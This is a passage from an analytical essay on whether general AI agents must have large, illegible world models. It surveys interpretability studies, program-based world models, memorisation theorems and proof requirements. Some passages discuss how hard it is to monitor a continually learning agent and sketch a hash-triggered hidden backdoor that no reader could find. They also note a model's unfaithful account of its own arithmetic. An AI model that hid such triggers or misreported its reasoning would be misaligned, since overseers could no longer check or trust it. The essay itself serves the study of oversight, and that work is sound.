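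1a3orn went further and argued that matrices may be the most readable option known to be workable. *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* compares them with other systems made of many simple connected units. Brain-like artificial neurons fire at irregular times, which makes their behaviour much harder to follow than a fixed sequence of matrix multiplications. If engineers stored the connections in physical devices instead of a file, even reading the strength of one connection could be a large project.

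1a3orn considers only systems of this kind because neither evolution nor engineers had found another route to general intelligence, but admits that this is not proof. 1a3orn also doesn't consider combinations, such as a neural network that writes a readable program.

### One line of Python and a trained network

Mayer's best evidence that format matters was clock arithmetic. On a clock with 113 hours, 100 + 50 = 37, and the Python expression `(a + b) % 113` gives the answer. Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a small transformer on this task and worked out how it found its answers. As *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) summarises their findings, the network places the numbers on circles and adds angles. It works roughly like this:

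1. For each of a few frequencies k, usually between three and eight of them, the network places the number a on a circle at the angle $2\pi ka/113$. It does the same with b.
2. It multiplies the coordinates of the two points to find the cosine and sine of the combined angle, using rules such as $\cos(x+y) = \cos x \cos y - \sin x \sin y$.
3. It gives each possible answer c a score, and picks the highest:

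$$\text{score}(c) = \sum_k \cos\left(\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{113}\right)$$

For the right answer, every angle in the sum is a whole number of turns, so every cosine is 1. With only one frequency, two wrong answers would score about 0.998, and a small error in the arithmetic could give one of them the highest score. With several frequencies, a wrong answer that scores high at one frequency will usually score low at another, so the gap between the right answer and the wrong ones is much wider. Nanda and colleagues tested the explanation by removing parts of the network and checking that its performance changed as they expected.

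The explanation is much harder to follow than the line of Python, and this supports Mayer. But teachers explain this kind of arithmetic by turning the hand of a clock, first by a hours and then by b, and the network does nearly the same thing. Once someone has found the method, people can understand it and even replace the network with the line of Python.

Other networks trained on the same task use a different method, which researchers call the Pizza algorithm. Such a network places the two numbers on a circle and finds the midpoint of the straight line between them, instead of multiplying their coordinates. The midpoint lies on the line through the centre at half the combined angle, which is enough to work out the answer. If the two numbers are nearly opposite each other, the midpoint is too close to the centre to be useful, and the network has to rely on its other circles. *Uncovering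 a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* argues that such methods are versions of a single, more abstract algorithm, and tests this on several types of network and on clocks of many sizes. If that is right, people may not have to work out every new network from scratch.

Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator* reports the same idea in a full-sized language model, Llama 3.1 8B, which Meta built with 8 billion parameters. An addition module in the model's eighteenth layer places numbers on circles and uses them in problems about days of the week, months and other things. When the researchers moved a number's position on the circles, the model's behaviour changed, so the circles are part of how it calculates. The paper clearly explains one mechanism, and Goodfire is working on ways to find more at scale.

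In all these cases, researchers already knew what addition was, so they could compare what they found with a correct answer. Nobody has a one-line program to compare against for a task like calming an angry customer.

### World models written as programs

Large language models have made programs much easier to generate, and several groups have used them to write world models. In WorldCoder (2024), Hao Tang, Darren Key and Kevin Ellis had a language model write a Python program for the rules of simple grid games and revise the program as new evidence came in. WorldCoder needed much less experience than neural networks that learned by trial and error, and it could adapt to a related game by editing its code.

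PoE-World (2025), by Wasu Top Piriyakulkij and colleagues, extended the approach to the Atari games Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. It combines many small programs, each predicting part of what will happen, into a model of more than 4,000 lines. It learned from minutes of play and got a positive score on Montezuma's Revenge, where many AI systems score nothing. Also in 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind had a language model turn a game's written rules and some examples of play into a Python program that a standard search method could use to choose moves. The program and search together matched or beat the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro playing directly in nine of ten games.

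Khan, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *One Life to Learn*, took on a messier world. Crafter is a survival game similar to Minecraft, in which a player gathers wood and stone, makes tools, eats cows and fights zombies. Many events depend on chance, and a careless player soon dies. Their system, OneLife, has to learn the rules from a single game without rewards or goals. It works as follows:

1. A language model plays the game, with instructions to discover as many of its rules as it can.
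2. A program compares the state of the game before and after each move and lists everything that changed, such as the player's position or the amount of wood.
3. For each change, a language model writes a small law in Python. The law has a precondition, which determines when it applies, and an effect, which predicts the new value.
4. A training procedure gives each law a weight. It raises the weights of laws that predict well and lowers those of wrong ones towards zero.
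5. To predict the next state, the system finds the laws that apply, combines their predictions for each quantity and draws a value.

If several laws predict the same quantity o, OneLife combines them by the formula

$$p(o = v) \propto \prod_i \phi_i(v)^{\theta_i}$$

where $\phi_i(v)$ is the probability that law i gives to the value v, and $\theta_i$ is the law's weight. Suppose one law gives a skeleton an 80% chance of standing still and 10% each of stepping left or right, while another treats the three as equally likely. The second law has no effect on the result, whatever its weight. If the first has a weight of 1, the prediction is 80%, 10% and 10%. If its weight is 0.5, the prediction is about 59%, 21% and 21%. Training can therefore keep a law that is roughly right but too confident, and soften it.

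Khan and colleagues tested the models on scenes that covered all the main rules of the game. For each move, a model had to rank the true next state against 6 to 10 states that broke the rules, for example by letting the player make a tool without the materials. They also had each model generate the next state and counted the corrections that state needed.

| Model | True next state ranked first | Corrections per item in the state |
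|---|---|---|
| Random predictions | 8.5% | 0.809 |
| WorldCoder | 0.0% | 0.181 |
| OneLife's laws, weighted by PoE-World's method | 10.8% | 0.071 |
| OneLife's laws, without learned weights | 13.0% | 0.057 |
| OneLife | 18.7% | 0.058 |

WorldCoder probably scored zero because it writes one program that predicts a single outcome, which will usually be wrong in a game with so much chance. OneLife did better than PoE-World's method on 16 of 23 kinds of scene, but it still ranked a forbidden state above or level with the true one more than four times out of five. The game is itself a program that people wrote, so a readable and accurate model of it exists, but OneLife didn't find it.

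A rough model can be good enough for choosing between plans. In three tests, Khan and colleagues ran a good plan and a bad one inside OneLife's model. In one test, for example, the good plan was to make a pickaxe before mining stone, and the bad plan was to try mining it by hand. The better plan scored higher each time, but with two plans per test, guessing would get all three right one time in eight. In the fighting test, the model also gave the bad plan a score of 1.67, when its real score was 1.0.

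The laws themselves are easy to read. For instance, the law for making a stone pickaxe checks that the player has at least one piece of wood and one of stone, removes one of each and adds a pickaxe. It doesn't check for a nearby crafting table, which the game also requires. Anyone who knows the game can see the mistake in a minute and correct it by adding a condition. Finding and fixing the same mistake in a neural network could require a research project.

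Five of the published laws are 24 to 40 lines long, and average about 32. Byrnes's five million lines would hold around 156,000 laws of that length. Reading each one for a minute would take 2,600 hours, or a little under a year of eight-hour days. That would be a reasonable amount of time to spend checking an important system, if the names were as clear as they are in OneLife.

### Where the knowledge comes from

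OneLife's names are clear largely because people supplied them. Khan and colleagues rebuilt Crafter so that the game provides its state as a labelled list, with entries such as `player.inventory.stone` and `zombie.position`, and OneLife never has to recognize a zombie on a screen. PoE-World also started from a list of objects, which software written by other researchers extracted from Atari games, and it used more than 30 sets of instructions tailored to kinds of rule that people had identified in advance. A general agent in a kitchen would not be given such a list. It would need something to produce one, and at present that means a neural network, whose knowledge of how to recognize things like tires in bad photographs is unreadable.

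The language model also starts with a lot of information from its training. Khan and colleagues told the exploring model only general things about survival games, such as that there may be enemies and that players can make tools. They withheld the game's particular rules, such as that zombies chase the player. But the language model was almost certainly trained on text about Minecraft, and may have been trained on Crafter's own code, which has been public for years. It can guess most of the recipe from the words "wood", "stone" and "pickaxe" before it has tried anything.

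Wentworth's point about labels suggests a way to measure how much this helps. Researchers could replace every name in the game with a random string, change some of the rules so that they contradict Minecraft, and run the system again. If the new laws were nearly as accurate as the original ones, the system would be learning from what it observed. If accuracy fell sharply, most of the original world model would have come from the language model's parameters.

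Once the laws exist, the program runs without the language model, so anyone who reads the program has read everything the game player uses to predict the game. But a general agent keeps meeting new situations and would need the language model again for each one. Its readable programs would cover the situations it had already studied, while the knowledge that let it write them would still be in billions of unlabelled parameters. Reading such an agent would therefore also require reading a neural network.

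### How far people can read trained networks

Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, notes that nobody writes a generative AI model's answers into its code, as a programmer does with a character's lines in a video game. He thinks recent breakthroughs have put research on how to read neural networks on the right track, but that AI as a whole is further ahead and advancing very fast.

One of these breakthroughs was Anthropic's work on attribution graphs, published in March 2025. The researchers studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model then in public use. They trained a substitute for part of the network, made of features. Only a few features are active at any moment, which makes each one more likely to stand for one recognizable thing. The researchers labelled features by looking at the texts that activated them. For a given prompt, they then drew a graph of which features influenced which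 others on the way to the answer.

For example, the researchers asked the model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The graph showed features for Texas becoming active and then contributing to the answer, Austin. When they replaced the Texas features with ones for California, the model answered Sacramento. This is strong evidence that the model looked up the state as an intermediate step instead of recalling a memorized answer.

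Another graph showed how the model added 36 and 59. One set of features estimated the answer while another computed its last digit, and together they gave 95. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described carrying the one. A model's account of its reasoning is therefore no substitute for examining its internal computation.

The researchers said their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, a graph captured only part of the mechanism, and a person needed a few hours to understand the graph for a prompt of tens of words. At three hours each, a thousand prompts would take one person about a year and a half of full-time work.

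Researchers can also measure how much of a network they have captured by replacing part of it with the readable version and seeing how much worse the network performs. In 2024 OpenAI trained a tool called a sparse autoencoder to break GPT-4's activity down into 16 million features. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4's activity at one point in the network with the autoencoder's reconstruction, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with about a tenth of the computing power.

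*Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* warns that most papers on these tools make the damage look smaller than it is. They report the rise in loss (average surprise per token) on an ordinary scale, but a rise from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than one from 4.5 to 5.0, because the last improvements are the hardest. A tool that captures only half of a network's features, or even a tenth, might raise the loss by only a small fraction of a unit. To follow a calculation from start to finish, researchers also have to replace the activity in several layers at once, which may do further damage.

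The features these tools miss may matter most to someone checking a model for dangers. Common words and grammar account for most of a model's success at predicting text, so a readable version could predict text well and still leave out rare knowledge, about poisons for example.

In November 2025, OpenAI researchers tried making the network itself easier to read. They trained small transformers in which nearly all the connections were fixed at zero, so each neuron could interact with only a few others. One task was to close a piece of text in Python code with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The researchers found a tiny circuit that did this, in which one neuron detected a quotation mark, another registered whether it was single or double, and a later layer copied that information to the end of the text. On a set of simple tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than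 those in ordinary networks that predicted text equally well.

These networks needed between 100 and 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary ones of the same ability, so nobody is likely to build a leading model this way unless the method improves a great deal. The circuits were also hard to keep readable in networks with more than tens of millions of active connections. Removing fewer connections would take less computing power, but it would leave the circuits more tangled.

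This is evidence against the idea that networks are unreadable by nature. For now, it also supports gwern's suspicion that making a network readable makes it less useful, at least when this is done by restricting the network during training. The researchers also reported early results from using sparse networks to explain ordinary ones. If that works at scale, a company could train an ordinary network at the usual price, and the only extra expense would be explaining it.

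### Reading a model that keeps learning

Even a complete account of an agent's world model would soon be out of date if the agent kept learning. Byrnes raised this problem in an exchange with someone who hoped to inspect a brain-like world model before letting an agent use it. He imagined a model with 10 million unlabelled nodes and a billion connections. Understanding it would be a huge research project at best, and people would have to stop the system and repeat the project each time it learned more. Meanwhile, a competitor could be running 100,000 such systems at full speed.

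The other person suggested running a plan forward inside the world model to see whether it leads to mass deaths. Byrnes asked how anyone would know. The plan and its predicted result would each be a list of a few thousand node numbers, with nothing labeled "deaths". Simulating a plan is useful only if people can already read the part of the model that describes what matters to them.

Byrnes guessed that a person consults their world model about five times a second and changes it just as often. An agent that changed its model at that rate for 16 hours a day would make 288,000 changes a day. If every change came with a clear description, and a reader could check one every five seconds for eight hours a day, it would take 50 readers to keep up with one agent. The 100,000 systems in Byrnes's example would need five million readers.

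Most of those changes would be trivial, such as where the agent left a cup. A well-organised model would let people read only the changes to parts they care about, such as those that affect how the agent predicts human behaviour. In a model like OneLife's, each law names the quantities it changes, so a simple search could find those changes. The search would miss changes that look harmless individually but are harmful together, and it wouldn't work on an unlabelled network, which has no named quantities to search for.

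Engineers could also freeze the world model between inspections and keep recent experience in separate plain-language notes. Readers would then have to study the parameters only once per version. Today's language models work somewhat like this, since their parameters stay fixed while they read new documents. But an agent that could learn only by taking notes might be worse at picking up new skills, which would give an advantage to rivals without this restriction.

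Mayer's design would let the world model change but keep the learning algorithm fixed, so people would have to understand the algorithm only once and wouldn't have to worry that the system might rewrite it. They would still have to reread the world model as it changed.

The remaining possibility is to have machines read large models for us. In 2023 OpenAI used GPT-4 to write an explanation for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a much older language model. GPT-4 then used each explanation to predict when the neuron would be active, and the researchers scored the explanation by comparing the prediction with the neuron's actual activity. Only a little over 1,000 explanations, about a third of 1%, scored at least 0.8 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Scores were low partly because many neurons don't stand for any single thing. Today's models would probably do much better, because they are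 far more capable than GPT-4 and have better tools for finding features.

An automated reader can keep up with 288,000 changes a day, but it has to be very reliable, because misjudging one change in 10,000 would mean about 29 mistakes a day for each agent. People can estimate its error rate by checking a random sample of its explanations against what the model does on new inputs, but the sample could easily miss a rare explanation that is wrong about something dangerous. The reader would also be a large neural network, so people would be relying on one model they can't read to understand another.

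## What a proof of impossibility would have to show

OneLife missed some of Crafter's rules, and researchers can explain only part of what a large network does. These failures show that nobody has yet built a general agent with a small or readable world model. A proof that nobody ever could would have to cover every possible agent, including designs that no one has thought of. For size, the claim would need roughly this form:

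> Every agent that reaches performance P on environments E, within time T and with outside access A, has a world model of at least S bits, and the real world belongs to E.

If any of these letters is left open, the claim is either false or too vague to test.

### Why each letter has to be fixed

P is the standard the agent has to meet. An agent that answers yes/no questions by tossing a coin gets half of them right without a world model.

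A proof of impossibility would have to include a deadline, T, because an agent with unlimited time could store AlphaZero's short training code instead of its 160-megabyte network and repeat the training before every move.

A covers everything the agent can consult, such as a search engine or a human expert. A program that forwards every question to an expert can be very short.

The proof has to give a number for S, because a true bound can still be too small to matter. At the earlier estimate's rate of one fact every five seconds, a person could check about 13 megabytes in a year, so a proof that every general agent needs at least a kilobyte would not rule out reading the whole model.

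E is the hardest to choose, because "on environments E" can mean two things. It may mean that the agent has to do well in every environment in E, as in Legg's theorem, where E contains every sequence up to some complexity. Such a theorem doesn't apply to an agent that does well in the real world but badly elsewhere in E. The phrase may instead mean that in every environment in E, or nearly every one, any agent that does well there is large. The claim needs this second meaning to limit what real agents can be like.

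Mathematics can't establish that the real world belongs to E. A theorem about worlds made of coin tosses is true whatever the real world is like, so we can only find out whether it applies by examining the real world.

### A world of yes/no facts

A simple version of the claim is easy to prove. Suppose that the environment is a list of N yes/no facts, and that a fair coin toss decided each one. The agent can study the list for as long as it likes. It then loses access to the list and has to answer questions about it with an error rate of at most e, where e is no more than one half. On average over all possible lists, it must store

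$$S \ge N\,(1 - H(e)), \qquad H(e) = e \log_2\frac{1}{e} + (1-e)\log_2\frac{1}{1-e}$$

bits. H is the binary entropy, the average number of bits it takes to record one toss of a coin that lands heads a share e of the time. For a billion facts and a 10% error rate, the proof runs as follows:

1. Ask the agent about every fact and write down its answers. About 100 million of them are wrong.
2. Make a second list that marks which answers are wrong. This is like recording a billion tosses of a coin that lands heads 10% of the time, so it takes about 0.469 bits per answer, or 469 million bits.
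3. Anyone who has the agent's stored bits and the list of mistakes can reconstruct all the facts.
4. No method can record a billion fair coin tosses in fewer than a billion bits on average. The agent must therefore supply at least the remaining 531 million bits, or about 66 megabytes.

| Error rate | Minimum storage for a billion facts (megabytes) |
|---|---|
| 0% | 125 |
| 1% | 115 |
| 10% | 66 |
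| 25% | 24 |
| 40% | 3.6 |
| 50% | 0 |

Ambainis, Nayak and colleagues prove the same bound in *Dense Quantum Coding and a Lower Bound for 1-way Quantum Automata* and show that it is nearly exact. Storing 80% of the facts and guessing the rest gets 90% of the answers right and takes 100 megabytes. A more compact method is to prepare a catalogue of lists such that every possible list agrees with some entry on 90% of the facts, and store only the number of that entry. For a billion facts, their version of this method needs only about 210 bits more than the minimum. But the catalogue has roughly $2^{531{,}000{,}000}$ entries, too many to search, so a practical method has to store somewhat more.

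Quantum storage doesn't lower the minimum for long lists either. *Cryptography in a Quantum World* (2008) reports that Ashwin Nayak proved this in 1999. Quantum storage can help with a list of only two bits. Ambainis and colleagues found that a single quantum bit can hold two ordinary bits so that someone can recover either one, though not both, with 85% success, while a single ordinary bit can't do this any better than a coin toss.

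### How the minimum shrinks

The proof assumes that the agent cannot access the list when the questions arrive. If it could look up 800 million of the facts in time, it would have to store only the other 200 million, and at the same error rate the minimum would fall to about 13 megabytes. If it could look up all of them, the minimum would be zero.

The proof also assumes that the facts are independent. If some facts help to predict others, the whole list takes fewer than N bits to record. Call that smaller number B. The four steps still work, but they give only

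$$S \ge B - N\,H(e)$$

If a billion facts take 600 million bits to record, the minimum at 10% error is 131 million bits, or 16 megabytes. If they take less than 469 million, the formula gives no minimum. Suppose the list records which of a billion objects are edible, and one in ten is. An agent that always answers "no" is wrong 10% of the time without storing any of the list.

Some facts also matter more than others. If 10 million of the billion facts come up in 90% of the questions, an agent that stores only those, in 1.25 megabytes, and guesses the rest will be right 95% of the time. *Cryptography in a Quantum World* extends the bound to lists in which the agent recalls some facts more reliably than others. In the yes/no case, each fact adds $1 - H(e_i)$ bits to the minimum storage, where $e_i$ is the error rate for that fact, so a fact that the agent only guesses adds nothing.

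A general agent can look many things up, its facts overlap, and most of them rarely matter, so the 66-megabyte bound can't be applied to real agents. The argument that the world contains too many facts for a compact model is an informal version of the same bound and requires the same assumptions.

### When accurate learning requires memorising

In the toy world, the questions are about the stored facts themselves. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, proved that even a learner that only has to make good predictions about new cases often has to remember its examples after it has found the pattern.

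Feldman considers a learner that sorts items into classes, such as photographs of animals. Each class contains many subtypes, for instance one species of bird photographed from below. A few subtypes are common and a long tail of others is rare, so in a training set of n photographs, many subtypes appear exactly once. Some of these will make up about one in n of the photographs the learner meets later, and remembering the label will then pay off. Others are so rare that they will probably never come up again. With only one photograph of each, the learner can't tell which are which, so it does best by remembering every label. Feldman proves that

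$$\text{error} \ge \text{lowest possible error} + \tau_1 \times \text{(one-off examples the learner gets wrong)}$$

where the last term is an average count and $\tau_1$ measures how common a subtype is likely to be if it has appeared once. In his example there are 50,000 photographs and 50,000 subtypes, and the i-th most common subtype has a frequency proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the photographs are then one-offs. A learner that doesn't fit them has an error rate about 7 percentage points above the minimum, which is about 15% if there are ten classes.

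There is some evidence that real networks behave this way. Some training methods protect privacy by preventing a network from memorising individual labels. Feldman cites a case in which models trained this way scored 82.7% on photographs of house numbers, while the same models trained without privacy protection scored 92.8%. Private training also adds random noise, which may account for part of the gap.

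Remembering labels takes little space, though. With ten classes, a label takes about 3.3 bits, so the 8,500 one-offs in Feldman's example need only about 3.5 kilobytes. Brown, Bun and colleagues (2020), in *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?*, found tasks in which any learner that does nearly as well as possible must store a large part of the examples themselves. With n examples of d bits each, it must keep some fixed fraction of all nd bits.

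One of these tasks is a simplified model of predicting text. There are a million sources, each with its own random string of 1,000 bits. The learner sees a million examples, each the start of one source's string, cut off at a random point. It must predict how a new fragment continues. About 37% of the examples come from sources that appear only once. The learner doesn't know where the next fragment will end, so it has to store everything it has seen of those sources, an average of 500 bits each, or about 23 megabytes in total. If some of the bits in the examples are wrong, the learner has to store the errors too, because it can't tell them from the correct bits.

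These theorems limit what a learner can do with a given amount of data, but a good model may be smaller than any the learner could find with that data. In another of Brown and colleagues' tasks, the learner has to name the kind of object it is looking at. Suppose there are a million kinds, and each object has 10,000 yes/no features. For every kind, a few hundred of the features are always the same, and the others vary at random. After one example of each kind, the learner can't tell which features are fixed, so it has to store a large fraction of all of them, which takes on the order of a gigabyte. A person who knew the fixed features could list about 27 for each kind, at roughly 13 bits apiece, which comes to about 44 megabytes. (Both figures ignore constant factors.) The learner could find this smaller model if it had 20 examples of each kind, since a feature that stays the same in all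 20 is almost certainly fixed.

Learning a model can also take far more memory than storing it. Suppose there are 1,000 switches, and a lamp is on exactly when an odd number of the switches in some secret group are on. Recording which switches belong to the group takes 1,000 bits. But according to earlier work described by Brown and colleagues, a learner needs either memory on the order of a million bits or a number of examples that grows exponentially with the number of switches. A claim about S therefore has to specify whether it covers the finished model or the memory used to build it.

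Brown and colleagues assume that the sources or kinds are independent. They call this a significant simplification for language and images, but expect weaker results to hold without it. *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about data with many yes/no features when the learner has a single relevant example. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey of this research, says it is unclear whether such theorems apply to more typical datasets.

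The theorems are also easy to misapply. *T1* (2025) uses Brown and colleagues' result to argue that a small language model that checks sums must memorise an amount of data that grows with the cube of the largest number allowed, but needs to memorise nothing if it has a calculator. The calculator helps, but the claim about the model without one looks wrong, because addition follows a short rule and a model that has learned the rule doesn't need a table of sums.

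The theorems matter most for things a general agent has met only once or twice. An agent sees tires thousands of times, so it can find whatever pattern there is. It may meet a particular customer only once. It then has to remember the details without knowing which will be useful, or keep notes to consult later. Nobody has measured how much of general competence depends on one-off experiences.

### Recovering a world model from an agent's choices

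The theorem of Richens and colleagues comes closest to a statement about general agents. They prove that if an agent can achieve enough multi-step goals, an observer can work out from its choices alone how its environment behaves.

Suppose a tester wants to know how often a robot's gripper succeeds in picking up a cup. The tester lets the robot choose between two goals for its next 100 attempts, succeeding at most k times or succeeding more than k times. The robot commits to a goal with its first action, for example by pressing a green or red button, and must then make a proper attempt each time. If the gripper works 70% of the time, a competent robot will choose the first goal when k is well above 70 and the second when k is well below it. The tester varies k and finds that the robot switches near 70, which shows that the success rate is about 70%.

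Repeating this for every state and every action gives a complete model of the environment. If p is the true probability of some outcome and $\hat{p}$ is the tester's estimate, then

$$|\hat{p} - p| \le \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

where n is the largest number of subgoals that the agent can handle in sequence. The agent's chance of achieving any such goal is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. With p = 0.7, n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the estimate is within about 7 percentage points. With n = 10,001 it is within 2 points even if the agent has only a tenth of the best possible chance at each goal.

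Richens and colleagues tested the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the average error still shrank in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. The theorem doesn't cover agents whose goals must all be met immediately after their first action, and Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent's choices need not reveal any of the probabilities.

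The assumptions about the environment are strict. It must have a finite number of states and fixed rules, the agent must be able to observe it fully, and every state must be reachable from every other. A kitchen doesn't meet the last condition, because a broken egg can't be made whole again.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes some of these restrictions. The extended theorem covers agents that choose randomly, if δ is below one half. At one half, an agent could toss a coin between the two goals every time and reveal nothing. For agents that don't choose randomly, the proof also needs only simpler choices, such as between succeeding r times in a row and failing s times in a row, so the agent must be able to achieve far fewer goals.

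Cifuentes's theorem also covers agents that can't fully observe their environment, but only if the goals refer to the environment's true state, which means an agent could achieve a goal without noticing. If the goals refer to what the agent observes, the theorem can fail. For example, an agent to which everything looks the same can be as good as possible at goals about what it sees while knowing nothing about the world. Cifuentes adds that the theorem may also fail if the agent loses points for being slow. Both exceptions matter because real agents have deadlines and judge their success by what they observe.

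#### What the theorem implies about size

Where the theorem does hold, it gives a lower limit on the agent's complexity. The tester's procedure is the same for every agent and environment, and its only input is the agent's behaviour. Running a fixed procedure can add only a constant to an object's complexity, so

$$K(\text{agent}) \ge K(\text{recovered model}) - c$$

where c is the length of the tester's procedure, including the list of states and actions it has to ask about. The agent can't be much simpler than the model recovered from it.

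This gives no figure until someone knows how complex the recovered model is. Imagine two machines, each with a 1,000-position dial and buttons numbered 1 to 10. On the first, button k turns the dial k places. On the second, the manufacturer chose at random where each button sends the dial from each position, while keeping every position reachable. Once built, both machines are deterministic, so every p is 0 or 1 and the tester recovers the model exactly. A few lines of code describe the first machine. Describing the second takes a table of 10,000 entries at about 10 bits each, or 12.5 kilobytes, and any agent that masters this machine must be about that complex. The theorem applies equally to both machines, and the difference in size comes entirely from the machines.

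The recovered model can also be much simpler than the world. An agent that handles only short sequences of subgoals needs only rough probabilities, and Richens and colleagues note that such an agent may never have to learn about rare events. The lower limit on the model's size therefore depends on how complex the world is at the level of detail the agent's goals require.

### Chaitin's theorem

Gregory Chaitin showed in the 1970s that there is a fixed limit on how high we can prove the Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of any particular string x to be. The obvious next step, proving that a long record of the real world has high complexity, therefore can't be taken beyond that limit. For any consistent set of axioms that includes basic arithmetic and whose theorems a program can list, there is a number L such that K(x) > L can't be proved from the axioms for any particular x. *On Constructivity and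 the Rosser Property* (2016) gives a precise version and adds that a program can calculate a suitable L from the axioms.

The proof works like Legg's proof that strong predictors can't be verified. Suppose that the axioms and the code for checking proofs take 10,000 bits, and that the axioms prove that a specific string has complexity above 20,000 bits. A program that searched for such a proof and printed the string would be only slightly longer than 10,000 bits, so the string's complexity couldn't be above 20,000. If the axioms prove only true statements about complexity, then they can't prove that any specific string's complexity is above 20,000.

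Shen (2015), in *Around Kolmogorov complexity*, roughly estimates that the limit is at most 100,000 bits (12.5 kilobytes) for most natural choices of axioms and programming language. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) uses 5,000 bits as an illustrative limit for the standard axioms of set theory. *Kolmogorov Complexity in perspective. Part I* (2010) reports Panu Raatikainen's objection that the limit depends heavily on the choice of programming language, so it doesn't measure how powerful the axioms are. This matters little for world models, because the limit is tiny compared with a gigabyte in any ordinary programming language.

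Shen gives the example of a million coin tosses. The resulting sequence almost certainly has a complexity above 100,000 bits, but nobody can prove this for that particular sequence. But counting the short programs is enough to prove that most sequences of that length are complex.

A proof that general agents need large world models must therefore start with a distribution over possible worlds and conclude that an agent that does well in a world drawn from it will almost certainly need at least S bits. The toy bound and the theorems of Feldman and of Brown and colleagues all have this form.

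A time limit of t steps removes Chaitin's obstacle in principle, but not in practice. There are finitely many programs shorter than S bits, so a computer could prove that $K^t$ is at least S by running each one for t steps and confirming that none prints the string. For S = 100,000, that would take about $2^{100{,}000}$ runs.

Someone would still have to argue that the real world is like a typical draw from the chosen distribution. If a pseudorandom generator had produced all the facts in the toy world, they would look like coin tosses, but an agent with the seed built in could be tiny. Repeated failures to compress data about the real world are evidence that it has no such short description, but they can't prove that none exists.

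### What it would take to prove that no one can read a model

A bound on the model's size wouldn't settle whether people can read it, because even a short program can be baffling if it is obfuscated, and a telephone directory is readable despite its length. A proof of illegibility would need a formal definition of a reader, such as a program that receives the agent's file and a question about the agent and must answer with limited time and memory. The agent would be illegible if no such reader did noticeably better than one that had seen only the agent's inputs and outputs.

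The result depends on those limits and on the questions. A reader with enough time can predict what the agent will do in a given situation by running it, so no agent would be illegible by that test. If the reader had only one second, even a telephone directory would be illegible. Running the agent doesn't answer questions about all situations at once, such as whether any input would make it do something harmful.

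The toy bound also applies to a reader who can keep only limited notes. Suppose an agent knows a billion independent yes/no facts perfectly, and a reader studies its file but can keep only one megabyte of notes. Like an agent with one megabyte of storage, the reader can predict at most about 55% of the agent's answers. However, a reader who can consult the file when a question comes up, as people do with a directory, may get every answer right.

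#### Why obfuscation is not enough

A programmer can easily write a short program whose readers can follow every line but can't tell which input will make it misbehave. Suppose the program computes a hash of its input (a scrambled 256-bit summary) and misbehaves if the hash equals a stored value. The code for this check may be only a dozen lines. But if the trigger is a random 256-bit string and the hash function is a good one, nobody knows how to find the trigger except by guessing among $2^{256}$ possibilities. Adding this code to a competent agent would produce a competent agent that no reader could fully check.

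This proves that some competent agents are hard to read, but a proof of impossibility would have to cover all of them. Deleting the dozen lines removes the hidden trigger and leaves the agent just as competent. Obfuscation in general can't prove that readable programs don't exist, because it always starts from a readable program that does the same job.

The file that contains an agent could also include a manual that explains its world model. A proof of universal illegibility would have to show that no competent agent could have such a manual short enough for the reader to finish. The nearest thing to an argument for this is that a world full of unrelated facts, like the toy world, has no short summary. But a manual can explain where each kind of fact is stored and how to check it, without listing the facts.

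### One working example is enough

People who believe a compact world model is possible have less to prove. To refute the impossibility claim for a given S, they need only one agent smaller than S bits that meets the standard P in the real world, within the same limits on time and outside access. They don't have to explain why it works or how anyone found it. To show that a legible model is possible, they need one general agent whose readers pass the test.

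The agent's size has to include any database it uses that A doesn't allow. The tests also have to be broad, because no one can try every task, and an agent might do well on a thousand and fail on the next.

A single example refutes only the values of S above its own size. A general agent that fits in 20 gigabytes would disprove the claim that 100 gigabytes are necessary, but would leave open whether one gigabyte is enough. In *Glass box learners want to be black box*, Cole Wyeth points out that we can approach the best possible method both by inventing better methods and by proving limits on what any method can do, but that the two need not meet. If any agent meets the standard, there is a smallest one, because sizes in bits are whole numbers, but people could build it without ever being able to prove that nothing smaller would do.

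Failing to find a general agent with a compact world model doesn't prove that none exists. An adult human is a general agent, but can't serve as an example because no one can copy what a person knows into a file and measure its size.
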